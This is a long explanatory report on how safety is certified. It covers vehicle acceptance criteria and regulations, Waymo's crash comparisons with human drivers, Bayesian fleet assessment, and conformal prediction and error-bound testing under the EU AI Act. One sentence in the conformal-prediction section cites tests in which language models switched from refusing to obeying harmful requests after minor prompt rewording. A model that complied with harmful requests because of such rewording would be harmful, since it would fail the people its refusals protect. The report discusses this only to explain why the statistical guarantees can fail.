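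The missing part can be large. Suppose a car has 1,000 undiscovered weaknesses, each of which would cause one death per billion hours of driving. Together they would cause one death per million hours, ten times the limit of 10⁻⁷. A million hours of test driving would reveal about one of them, and fixing it would lower the risk by 0.1 percent. The sum over known combinations would omit the other 999.

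The direct test would include about 30 fatal crashes in 30 million hours, even if nobody had predicted their causes. Decomposition makes testing feasible but gives up some of this protection against unforeseen causes.

Long test drives can still miss dangers if the routes are too easy. Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022) observe in *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* that validation targets usually set no minimum requirements for the scenarios they contain. A developer could then meet much of a target by driving on quiet motorways in good weather.

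Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing road testing, including simulation, and concluded that none can fully replace it. But developers can't drive the full distance that the acceptance criterion implies. A draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems. That amount is practical, but it is based on existing practice, not on the acceptance criterion.

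### How law uses the standard

ISO 21448 is voluntary, and a manufacturer can follow it without calculating a failure rate. Putze and colleagues found that none of its main clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy requires a developer to quantify risk. They also found that it never defines "hazardous behaviour", a term on which several of its central definitions depend. Two developers could therefore count different events and report rates that are not comparable.

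Some laws still rely on ISO 21448. According to Putze and colleagues, a German regulation on autonomous vehicles accepts compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. UN Regulation 157 requires vehicle assessors to be competent in the standard, and EU law requires the same for an earlier version. The UN and EU rules govern assessors' knowledge and do not make the standard's example calculations binding.

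### The EU's indicative limit

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers type approval of fully automated vehicles that serve a defined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. Manufacturers must set their own acceptance criteria, taking account of any available data on accidents, careful human driving and current technology. In a footnote, the Commission says that 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour "could be considered" for bringing such vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

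Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) call the figure "merely one example" in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval*, guidance published by the Commission's research centre. They suggest comparing a robotaxi with a taxi and a driverless shuttle with a bus. They also warn that accident statistics include careless drivers, so a limit based on them may be looser than one based on careful drivers. The French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, DGITM (2022), published death and injury rates for different uses to help with such comparisons.

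The binding part of the regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement matters because a car could be safer on average but more dangerous to cyclists.

The regulation does set firm numbers for some known scenarios. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in while travelling 60 km/h slower, the car must avoid a collision when at least 1.64 seconds remain before impact. That time comes from the physics of braking. It allows 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s², half of which counts as delay:

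16.7 ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds,

where 16.7 is the speed difference in metres per second. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in, and a manufacturer that uses different parameters must justify them. An approval authority can check these limits with a modest number of runs on a track. Passing them shows that the car can avoid the collision, but not how often it would fail to.

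The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the processes it uses to find and control risks throughout the vehicle's life. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. Assessors spot-check the safety argument, and the authority conducts or witnesses tests on tracks and roads, because the regulation does not allow approval based on simulation alone. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-relevant events. In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) amended the regulation, including its rules on how manufacturers ensure that other companies that help develop the vehicle manage safety.

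### The competent and careful driver

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and hand control back to the driver when necessary. Its safety benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, rather than a limit on deaths per hour. Mercedes-Benz says its Drive Pilot, which Germany approved, meets this regulation.

Guidance annexed to the regulation describes this driver numerically. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. Engineers can calculate which collisions this driver would avoid and test whether the system avoids them too. The model therefore makes a vague standard testable, but only for situations described in advance. Assessors also audit the manufacturer's safety analysis and processes.

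The UN's newer regulation also covers fully driverless vehicles. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes vehicle rules, adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is numbered 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and should come into force in early 2027. The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation, which is relevant to countries without type approval, such as the United States.

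Regulation 185 keeps the competent and careful driver as its general standard. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the parallel draft regulation as built around a safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence) rather than a single performance figure. Minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs record that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This leaves much of the decision to assessors, whose judgement may differ between countries.

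### Britain's decision not to set a number

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall. The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten principles, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and Parliament should receive the final statement in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

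The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. It argued that trials in Britain would be too small to show whether a vehicle met the target. It also saw problems with the benchmark, because roads differ in safety and local collision records are not always reliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle.

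If 100 cars in a trial each drive ten hours a day for a year without a fatal crash, they accumulate 365,000 hours. The 95 percent upper limit on their fatal crash rate is then one in about 120,000 hours, which is 82 times the EU's indicative rate.

The draft relies on observed behaviour instead. Officials have adapted the assessment framework that British driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. These tests may suit humans because a person who drives well for an hour has usually learned skills that carry over to other roads. But a neural network may drive as well for that hour and then fail in a situation that any examiner would find easy.

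Britain will therefore combine the authorisation test with type approval and monitoring after release. The minister must report each year on how safely the vehicles have performed.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Limit on overall failure rate | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Developer chooses whether to set one | Hazard analysis, tests, release argument, monitoring |
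| EU 2022/1426 | In force | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as guidance | Audit, safety argument, witnessed tests, reporting |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | None; model driver for known scenarios | Audit, safety analysis, tests |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted, not yet in force | None | Audit, safety case, tests, monitoring |
| British safety principles | Draft | None | Type approval, authorisation test, annual report |

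### Should regulators require a number?

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected to the EU's draft because it let manufacturers define their own criteria. The group wanted regulators to set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers to show that they meet it. Its argument is strong because a company that chooses its own limit has an interest in choosing an easy one. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to do what EUROCONTROL did when ACAS Xa missed a criterion for its alerts, which was to reinterpret the disappointing result.

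A numerical limit can also improve the engineering. Developers who divide a limit of 10⁻⁷ among the car's dangerous behaviours have to write down how often they expect each one and how often it would kill someone. Other people can then challenge specific assumptions, such as "1 collision in 100 is fatal", that a promise to be as safe as a careful driver would leave out.

The case against a numerical target is that developers who can't test for 30 million hours can still reach the figure by multiplying enough small probabilities, and the result looks equally precise whether those probabilities were measured or guessed. The calculation also omits scenarios that nobody has imagined. Putze and colleagues still favour quantification, but want developers to validate each probability for the system in question or justify leaving it out.

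A regulator could get much of the benefit by requiring both the limit the design aims for, with the assumptions behind it, and the rate that testing alone supports at a stated confidence. For the British trial above, these might be one death in 10 million hours and one in 120,000 hours. The approval authority could see from the gap how much of the safety case rests on decomposition, simulation and judgement. Crash records after release could gradually narrow the gap.

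## Driverless fleets in service: crash rates compared with human drivers

Britain's trials may be too small to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has already driven enough miles in the United States to compare injury crash rates. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By Waymo's count, they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

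### How the comparison works

Operators of driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo sorts its reports by outcome, regardless of fault, and compares them with human crash rates from police records. The counts below are derived from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

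| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo makes several adjustments to the human rate:

- **Roads.** It counts only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways.
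- **Location.** Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so it gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most.
- **Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Correcting for this raises the human injury rate by 47 percent. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo doesn't correct the other two outcomes.
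- **Vehicles instead of crashes.** In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in a crash, because most crashes involve more than one. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles, so the second figure is the fair comparison.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. In one from 2025, which covers 56.7 million miles, they found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

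The benefit varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation shows how close it is. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about six. If fatal crashes happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k is

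e⁻⁶ × 6ᵏ ÷ k!

Waymo has had three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three should have been fatal, unless there was another fatal crash for which it could not get the police report.

| Fatal crashes | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0 or 1 | 1.7% |
| 0 to 2 | 6% |
| 0 to 3 | 15% |

Zero or one fatal crashes over this distance would be good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower than human drivers' rate, but two or three would not. Even if Waymo's rate were half the human rate, its cars would have only a 20 percent chance of having that few.

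### Company data and the choice of benchmark

Waymo has an interest in the result, but its crash data are public, and the IIHS researchers reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

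The study isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the operators wrote the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify these descriptions and found that they left out the airbag deployment in at least 18 percent of the crashes where the report form recorded one. Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment.

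The choice of human benchmark makes more difference. These are the human injury crash rates per million miles in the two sources.

| Area | IIHS | Waymo | Waymo's figure ÷ IIHS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 5.3 |

Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, which is roughly the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Most of the remaining difference in San Francisco probably comes from location, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's weighting is reasonable for a taxi service that works mainly in the dense centre. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the reduction would be about 64 percent using the IIHS rate, corrected only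 for unreported crashes.

Both benchmarks describe average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues point out that crashing less often than these drivers doesn't by itself make a fleet safe. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for the competent and careful driver in the UN and British rules, because nobody records the mileage of such drivers. Insurance data allow a partial comparison with better-equipped cars. In a study of 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

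### Empty cars, weather and new software

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang compared the share of crashes that injured someone, which was 28 percent for driverless cars and 66 percent for human drivers. The share was 44 percent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell about as much as injury crashes. This is a strong reply, but the injury figures still include the effect of empty cars.

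The results also apply only to the conditions in the data. None of the cities gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because human mileage data don't include it. According to Quartz (2026), analysts objected that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

Waymo's total also combines many software versions. The company argues that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the data would make the results less certain. In 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes, enough for a useful comparison with a new software version, but only about two with a serious injury or death. A version no better than human drivers would have a 12 percent chance of causing none of these serious crashes over that distance. The combined record is therefore weak evidence of how often the current version causes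 them.

### School buses and faults shared by the whole fleet

Waymo's cars have passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing or a stop arm extended, sometimes after first slowing down or stopping. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*) to update their software.

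In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA has not reached a conclusion, and Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March.

The crash comparison could not have revealed this hazard. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the incidents did not count toward its crash rate. Any of them could have become a serious crash if a child had stepped out from behind the bus.

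The later incidents show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but they don't show whether it helped, because the fleet was growing quickly. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so at least a third of its miles to June 2026 came in 2026. A better measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus.

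The case also shows how a fleet differs from a population of human drivers. One person who ignores school buses is a danger in one place, but Waymo's cars share software and can make the same mistake in every city. In early 2026 they drove nearly 4 million miles a week. If an update caused one fatal crash per million miles and went to every car at once, it would cause about four in the first week. Human drivers covering the same weekly mileage would have about one every 11 weeks. Crash data from before the update would not reveal this danger, and the confidence intervals don't account for it because they are calculated as if crashes happen independently.

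### Adding prior belief to the miles

Regulators have to decide on a new fleet long before it has driven 271 million miles, so they may want to count other evidence too, such as simulation or checks on a backup system. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with road miles, but few assessors could justify a prior probability for every possible failure rate.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose conservative Bayesian inference, which requires an assessor to state only part of a prior belief. In their main example, the assessor is 90 percent sure that the cars' fatality rate is at most one hundredth of the human rate. The assessor also sets a minimum possible rate, because even perfect software can't prevent every fatal accident, such as one caused by a burst tyre. Many prior distributions fit these two beliefs,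 and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

If there are no deaths, the least favourable prior puts the 90 percent exactly at the developer's goal and the other 10 percent just above the limit that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ is the prior belief of 0.9, ε is the goal and p is the limit. Here p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

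An assessor who starts 90 percent sure reaches 95 percent confidence after 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior. Cars that only matched the human rate would have a 47 percent chance of driving that far without a death, so the assessor's doubt falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent. An assessor who started only 10 percent sure would need 476 million miles.

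The 69 million miles raised the confidence only from 90 to 95 percent, so most of it came from the prior belief, as Littlewood and Strigini found for aircraft software. Being 90 percent sure before road testing that a car is a hundred times as safe as a human driver is a very strong belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could rest on a separate safety system that stops the car when something goes wrong and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. But such a system helps only with dangers it detects, and a car that drives past a school bus may not detect a problem.

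The conservative method requires many more miles after a death. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the assessor with the 90 percent belief needs 3.9 billion miles, while an assessor who began by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. This is because, under what is now the least favourable prior, good cars almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that these cars are not good.

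With this method, an assessor can also give partial credit for miles driven by an earlier software version or in another city. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the number of extra miles the new version needs to drive depends on how sure the assessor is that it is at least as safe as the old one.

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Extra miles without a death |
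|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed, because the assessor's strong belief about meeting the goal applied only to the old version. This approach is more useful than always restarting the count or always keeping the old miles, although an assessor may find it hard to justify 99 percent instead of 80.

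### Releasing cars in stages

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies similar reasoning to fleet size. An operator starts with few cars, so an accident in the first period is unlikely even if the cars' safety is uncertain. Each period without an accident then supports a larger fleet in the next.

Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a fleet's cars will never cause a death and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they cause one every 10 million miles on average. The risk of a death in the first million miles is about 1 percent. After 20 million miles without a death, the chance that the cars are dangerous falls to 1.5 percent, and the risk of a death over the next 10 million miles is also about 1 percent.

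Dangerous cars would still cause their first death after about 10 million miles on average, however gradually the operator released them. But with a gradual release, fewer cars would be on the road when it happened, so the operator could stop them before many more people died. Sending each software update to a small part of the fleet first likewise limits the harm from a shared fault, and an operator loses that protection if it updates every car at once.

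### How US authorities use the records

The federal government doesn't approve driverless cars on the basis of their crash records. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA collects crash reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, as it did with the school buses. California requires permits for driverless service, but a company doesn't have to beat a human crash rate to get one. In October 2023, the state suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

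Waymo uses a safety case and its own acceptance criteria, rather than the comparison with human drivers, to decide when to release software. It then uses the crash record to check whether that process worked.

No federal rule requires operators to report their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for this comparison. Teoh and colleagues could therefore count Cruise's crashes but not calculate its crash rate. They recommend that every operator report its miles by month and location, separating driverless miles from supervised ones. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

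## Conformal prediction and sampled error bounds as AI certificates

American operators of driverless cars don't have to disclose their mileage, but the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to tell customers how accurate those systems are. High-risk systems include AI for hiring and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component of a regulated product. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or say how much evidence a provider needs. Several statistical methods could supply accuracy figures, but they rest on very different assumptions.

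### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article sets no error limit or confidence level.

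These rules don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late.

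A system that meets a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the law, so these standards could give "appropriate" a testable meaning. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published. In its *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project on accuracy. The accuracy standard will not be specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to set separate error limits for products such as hiring software and medical devices.

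The choice of metric matters as much as the limit. Davenport, in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, imagines a cancer that 1 percent of patients have. A test that finds every cancer but also flags 2 percent of healthy patients is wrong for 1.98 percent of all patients. A test that always answers "no cancer" is wrong for only 1 percent, so it has higher overall accuracy even though it never finds a cancer.

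Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to the AI Act's accuracy rules. The guide recommends statistical significance tests and lists confidence intervals among the ways to report uncertainty, but it leaves the metric and its minimum value to the provider. It also notes that the Act's annex on technical documentation calls for accuracy figures for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

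A draft international standard on neural networks (ISO, 2025) goes further and requires developers to set a threshold before they test robustness, which is how well a system keeps its performance when conditions vary. In tests with a known disturbance, the system passes if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.25 percent, a system that fails 2 of 1,000 tests passes with a measured rate of 0.2 percent, even though the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its true failure rate is about 0.63 percent. The limits for glucose monitors avoid this problem because they apply to the confidence bound.

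### How split conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, developers split their data and keep some labelled cases, the calibration set, out of training. If n is the number of calibration cases and α the permitted share of misses, the procedure is as follows:

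1. For each calibration case, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and pick out number k, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
3. For a new case, put every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q into the set.

Suppose a model grades eye disease, the developers want 80 percent coverage, and they have nine calibration cases with these scores:

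0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60, 0.85.

Here k is 10 × 0.8, or 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.60. The set for a new patient contains every grade that the model gives at least a 40 percent probability. If the model gives 50 percent to "none", 42 percent to "mild" and 8 percent to "severe", the set is "none or mild". If it gives 97 percent to "severe", the set contains only "severe".

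If the new patient is like the nine calibration patients, the new patient's score, which nobody knows yet, is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. The set contains the correct grade whenever that score is among the eight lowest, which happens 8 times in 10. This proof doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its probabilities are accurate. A bad model has high scores, so its sets are larger.

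The method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases. With fewer, k exceeds n and the set has to include every answer. The minimum is 19 cases for 95 percent coverage and 999 for 99.9 percent. Limiting misses to one in a billion would take almost a billion cases, so conformal prediction does not avoid the need for very large samples at the failure rates that aviation requires.

### What the guarantee assumes

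The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally likely to occur in any order. Independent cases from an unchanging source satisfy this condition. It may fail if the new case comes from a different hospital, a new camera or a later year than the calibration cases. It also fails if the calibration cases are many photographs of a few patients and the system will be used on other patients.

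Even with exchangeable cases, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developers could have drawn. They draw only one, and its cases may be unusually easy, which makes q too low and the prediction sets too small. If the scores have no ties, the true coverage from one calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For a target of 90 percent, this distribution gives these results.

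| Calibration cases | Coverage that 1 calibration set in 20 falls below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 84.8% |
| 1,000 | 88.4% |
| 10,000 | 89.5% |

A certificate for "90 percent coverage" could therefore belong to a system with 85 percent coverage, even if the developers did everything correctly. They can guard against this by choosing a higher score. With 1,000 cases, the standard formula picks the 901st-lowest score. Choosing the 916th instead gives 95 percent confidence that this system's own coverage is at least 90 percent. A regulator should ask for this claim about the system's own coverage, because it approves one calibrated system, not the average of all those the developers might have produced.

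### Coverage for groups and individuals

The guarantee also averages over cases. If coverage is 95 percent for nine tenths of patients and 45 percent for the rest, the average is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The system meets its target, although its sets are wrong more often than right for one patient in ten.

If developers name the groups in advance, they can prevent this by calculating a separate q from each group's calibration cases. Each group then gets its own 90 percent guarantee. Developers can also define groups by the correct answer. Calibrating separately on patients with a disease guarantees that the set includes the disease for at least 90 percent of such patients, which is close to a guarantee of sensitivity.

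Guaranteeing an error rate for each group requires more data. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, so 1,000 calibration cases per group would mean about a million cases. Each guarantee is still an average over its group, so a smaller group within it can do badly even when the guarantee holds.

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every individual input. Statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can promise this for inputs such as photographs unless its sets are too large to be informative. A detailed photograph practically never occurs twice, so the calibration set contains no other case with exactly the same input and can't rule out any answer for it. To keep the guarantee whatever the correct answer is, a method has to include nearly every possible answer in its set.

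A weaker guarantee is possible, such as 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 5 percent of cases, including groups nobody has thought of. Overall coverage of 99.5 percent is enough, because a group of that size with more than 10 percent misses would alone push overall misses above 0.5 percent. The prediction sets will be much larger, though, and no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

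### Adjusting for changed conditions

If the mix of cases changes after calibration, developers can weight each calibration case by the frequency of its type in use divided by that type's frequency in the calibration set. Suppose 10 percent of the calibration images show fog, but half of the images in use will. Each foggy image then gets a weight of 5 and each clear one a weight of 0.56. Developers then choose q so that the scores up to q carry the required share of the total weight.

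Weighting makes the sample less informative, so 1,000 cases with these weights provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. The adjustment also works only if the developers know the new frequencies and if fog still affects the images in the same way. If the calibration set has no images of snow, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

Another version does not assume exchangeability. It widens the prediction sets a little after each miss and narrows them after each success, which keeps the long-run share of misses near the target however the data change. But it needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. It also controls only the average miss rate over time, so all the misses could fall on snowy days.

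### Sets that are too large to use

High coverage is easy to achieve with uninformative sets. A program that lists every possible answer 90 percent of the time and gives an empty set otherwise has exactly 90 percent coverage without looking at the input. A coverage claim therefore needs to include the size of the sets, preferably for each group.

Average coverage may also understate the error rate that matters, depending on how people use the sets. Suppose half of a system's sets contain one answer and are right 82 percent of the time, while the other half contain several and are right 98 percent of the time, so overall coverage is 90 percent. If a doctor treats single answers as settled and orders more tests for the rest, the error rate that matters is the 18 percent among single answers.

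For language models, the method carries over directly to multiple-choice questions. Free text is harder because nobody can list every possible answer. Developers can split an answer into factual claims and delete the least certain ones, calibrating the threshold so that 90 percent of answers contain no false claims. An answer with almost no claims left is the equivalent of an oversized set. People also have to check the claims in every calibration answer, and they may disagree about which are true.

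Exchangeability also fails easily for text. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite tests in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after minor changes to the prompt's form. A threshold calibrated on one style of prompt may therefore give the wrong coverage for another, even if the questions mean the same thing.

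### Functional trustworthiness

Conformal prediction changes what a system outputs. A certifier can also leave the system alone and test how often it is wrong. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe how the certification company TÜV Austria does this. Their central concept is functional trustworthiness, which Bernhard Nessler and others proposed in 2023. It has three requirements:

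- a precise statistical definition of the application domain
- minimum performance requirements based on the risk
- a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from the domain.

A statistical definition of the domain amounts to an operational profile. For software that sorts job applications, the domain might be all applications to one employer in a year. A random sample of those applications would support a claim about the software's performance for that employer, but not for another employer with different applicants.

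The calculation is the same as for an ordinary acceptance test. Suppose the software may make errors on at most 5 percent of applications, and the certifier tests 1,000. The software passes if it makes no more than 38 errors, which shows with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below the limit. Software with a true error rate of 3 percent would pass about 94 percent of the time. At 4 percent, it would still meet the requirement but would pass only about 41 percent of the time.

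Adding requirements makes passing harder. If a system has a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, one for each group of applicants, its chance of passing all ten is 35 percent. Developers who want a certificate for every group need larger samples or a system that is well within the limits.

The test assumes nothing about the model and does not rely on a bell curve. Its weak point is the sample. TÜV Austria has audited several systems already in use, and Schweighofer and colleagues list the problems auditors often found: badly defined domains, neglected biases, no checks for changes in the data over time, and data leakage, in which information from the test cases gets into training and can make a system look more accurate than it is.

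The approach suits error rates of a few percent or a few in a thousand, which an auditor can measure with a practical number of cases. But someone has to set the minimum performance, and the AI Act leaves it open.

### A failure limit set by an authority

Levy and Perl want to separate that decision from the testing. In the first stage, before anyone tests the system, a public authority sets and publishes an acceptable failure probability and a domain of disturbances that the system must tolerate, such as glare on a camera or variations in phrasing. In the second stage, the developer calculates an upper bound on the failure probability with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

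The first stage improves on Article 15 because the company no longer chooses the limit it has to meet, and everyone has a definite claim to check by repeating the test. The problem is in the second stage.

RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, examines one input at a time. For a photograph of a pedestrian, it works like this:

1. It makes many randomly disturbed copies of the photograph, none changed by more than a set amount.
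2. It runs each copy through the network and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It checks with the Anderson-Darling test, a standard test of whether data fit a distribution, whether these confidences follow a bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and checks again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold.

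Suppose the confidence in the best wrong answer averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a value that follows a bell curve exceeds that point about once in a billion times. RoMA could produce this estimate from 1,000 copies even if none of them failed, whereas the rule of three would support only an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate.

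gRoMA, the global version, extends this to a whole category, such as all images of pedestrians. It draws images at random, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, which also appeared in the test-set calculation for aircraft, to limit how far this average could be from the true one.

RoMA needs no access to the network's weights, so an outside body could run it on a commercial product. Levy and Perl report that its estimates were within 1 percent of exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger problems.

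### What RoMA and gRoMA leave unproved

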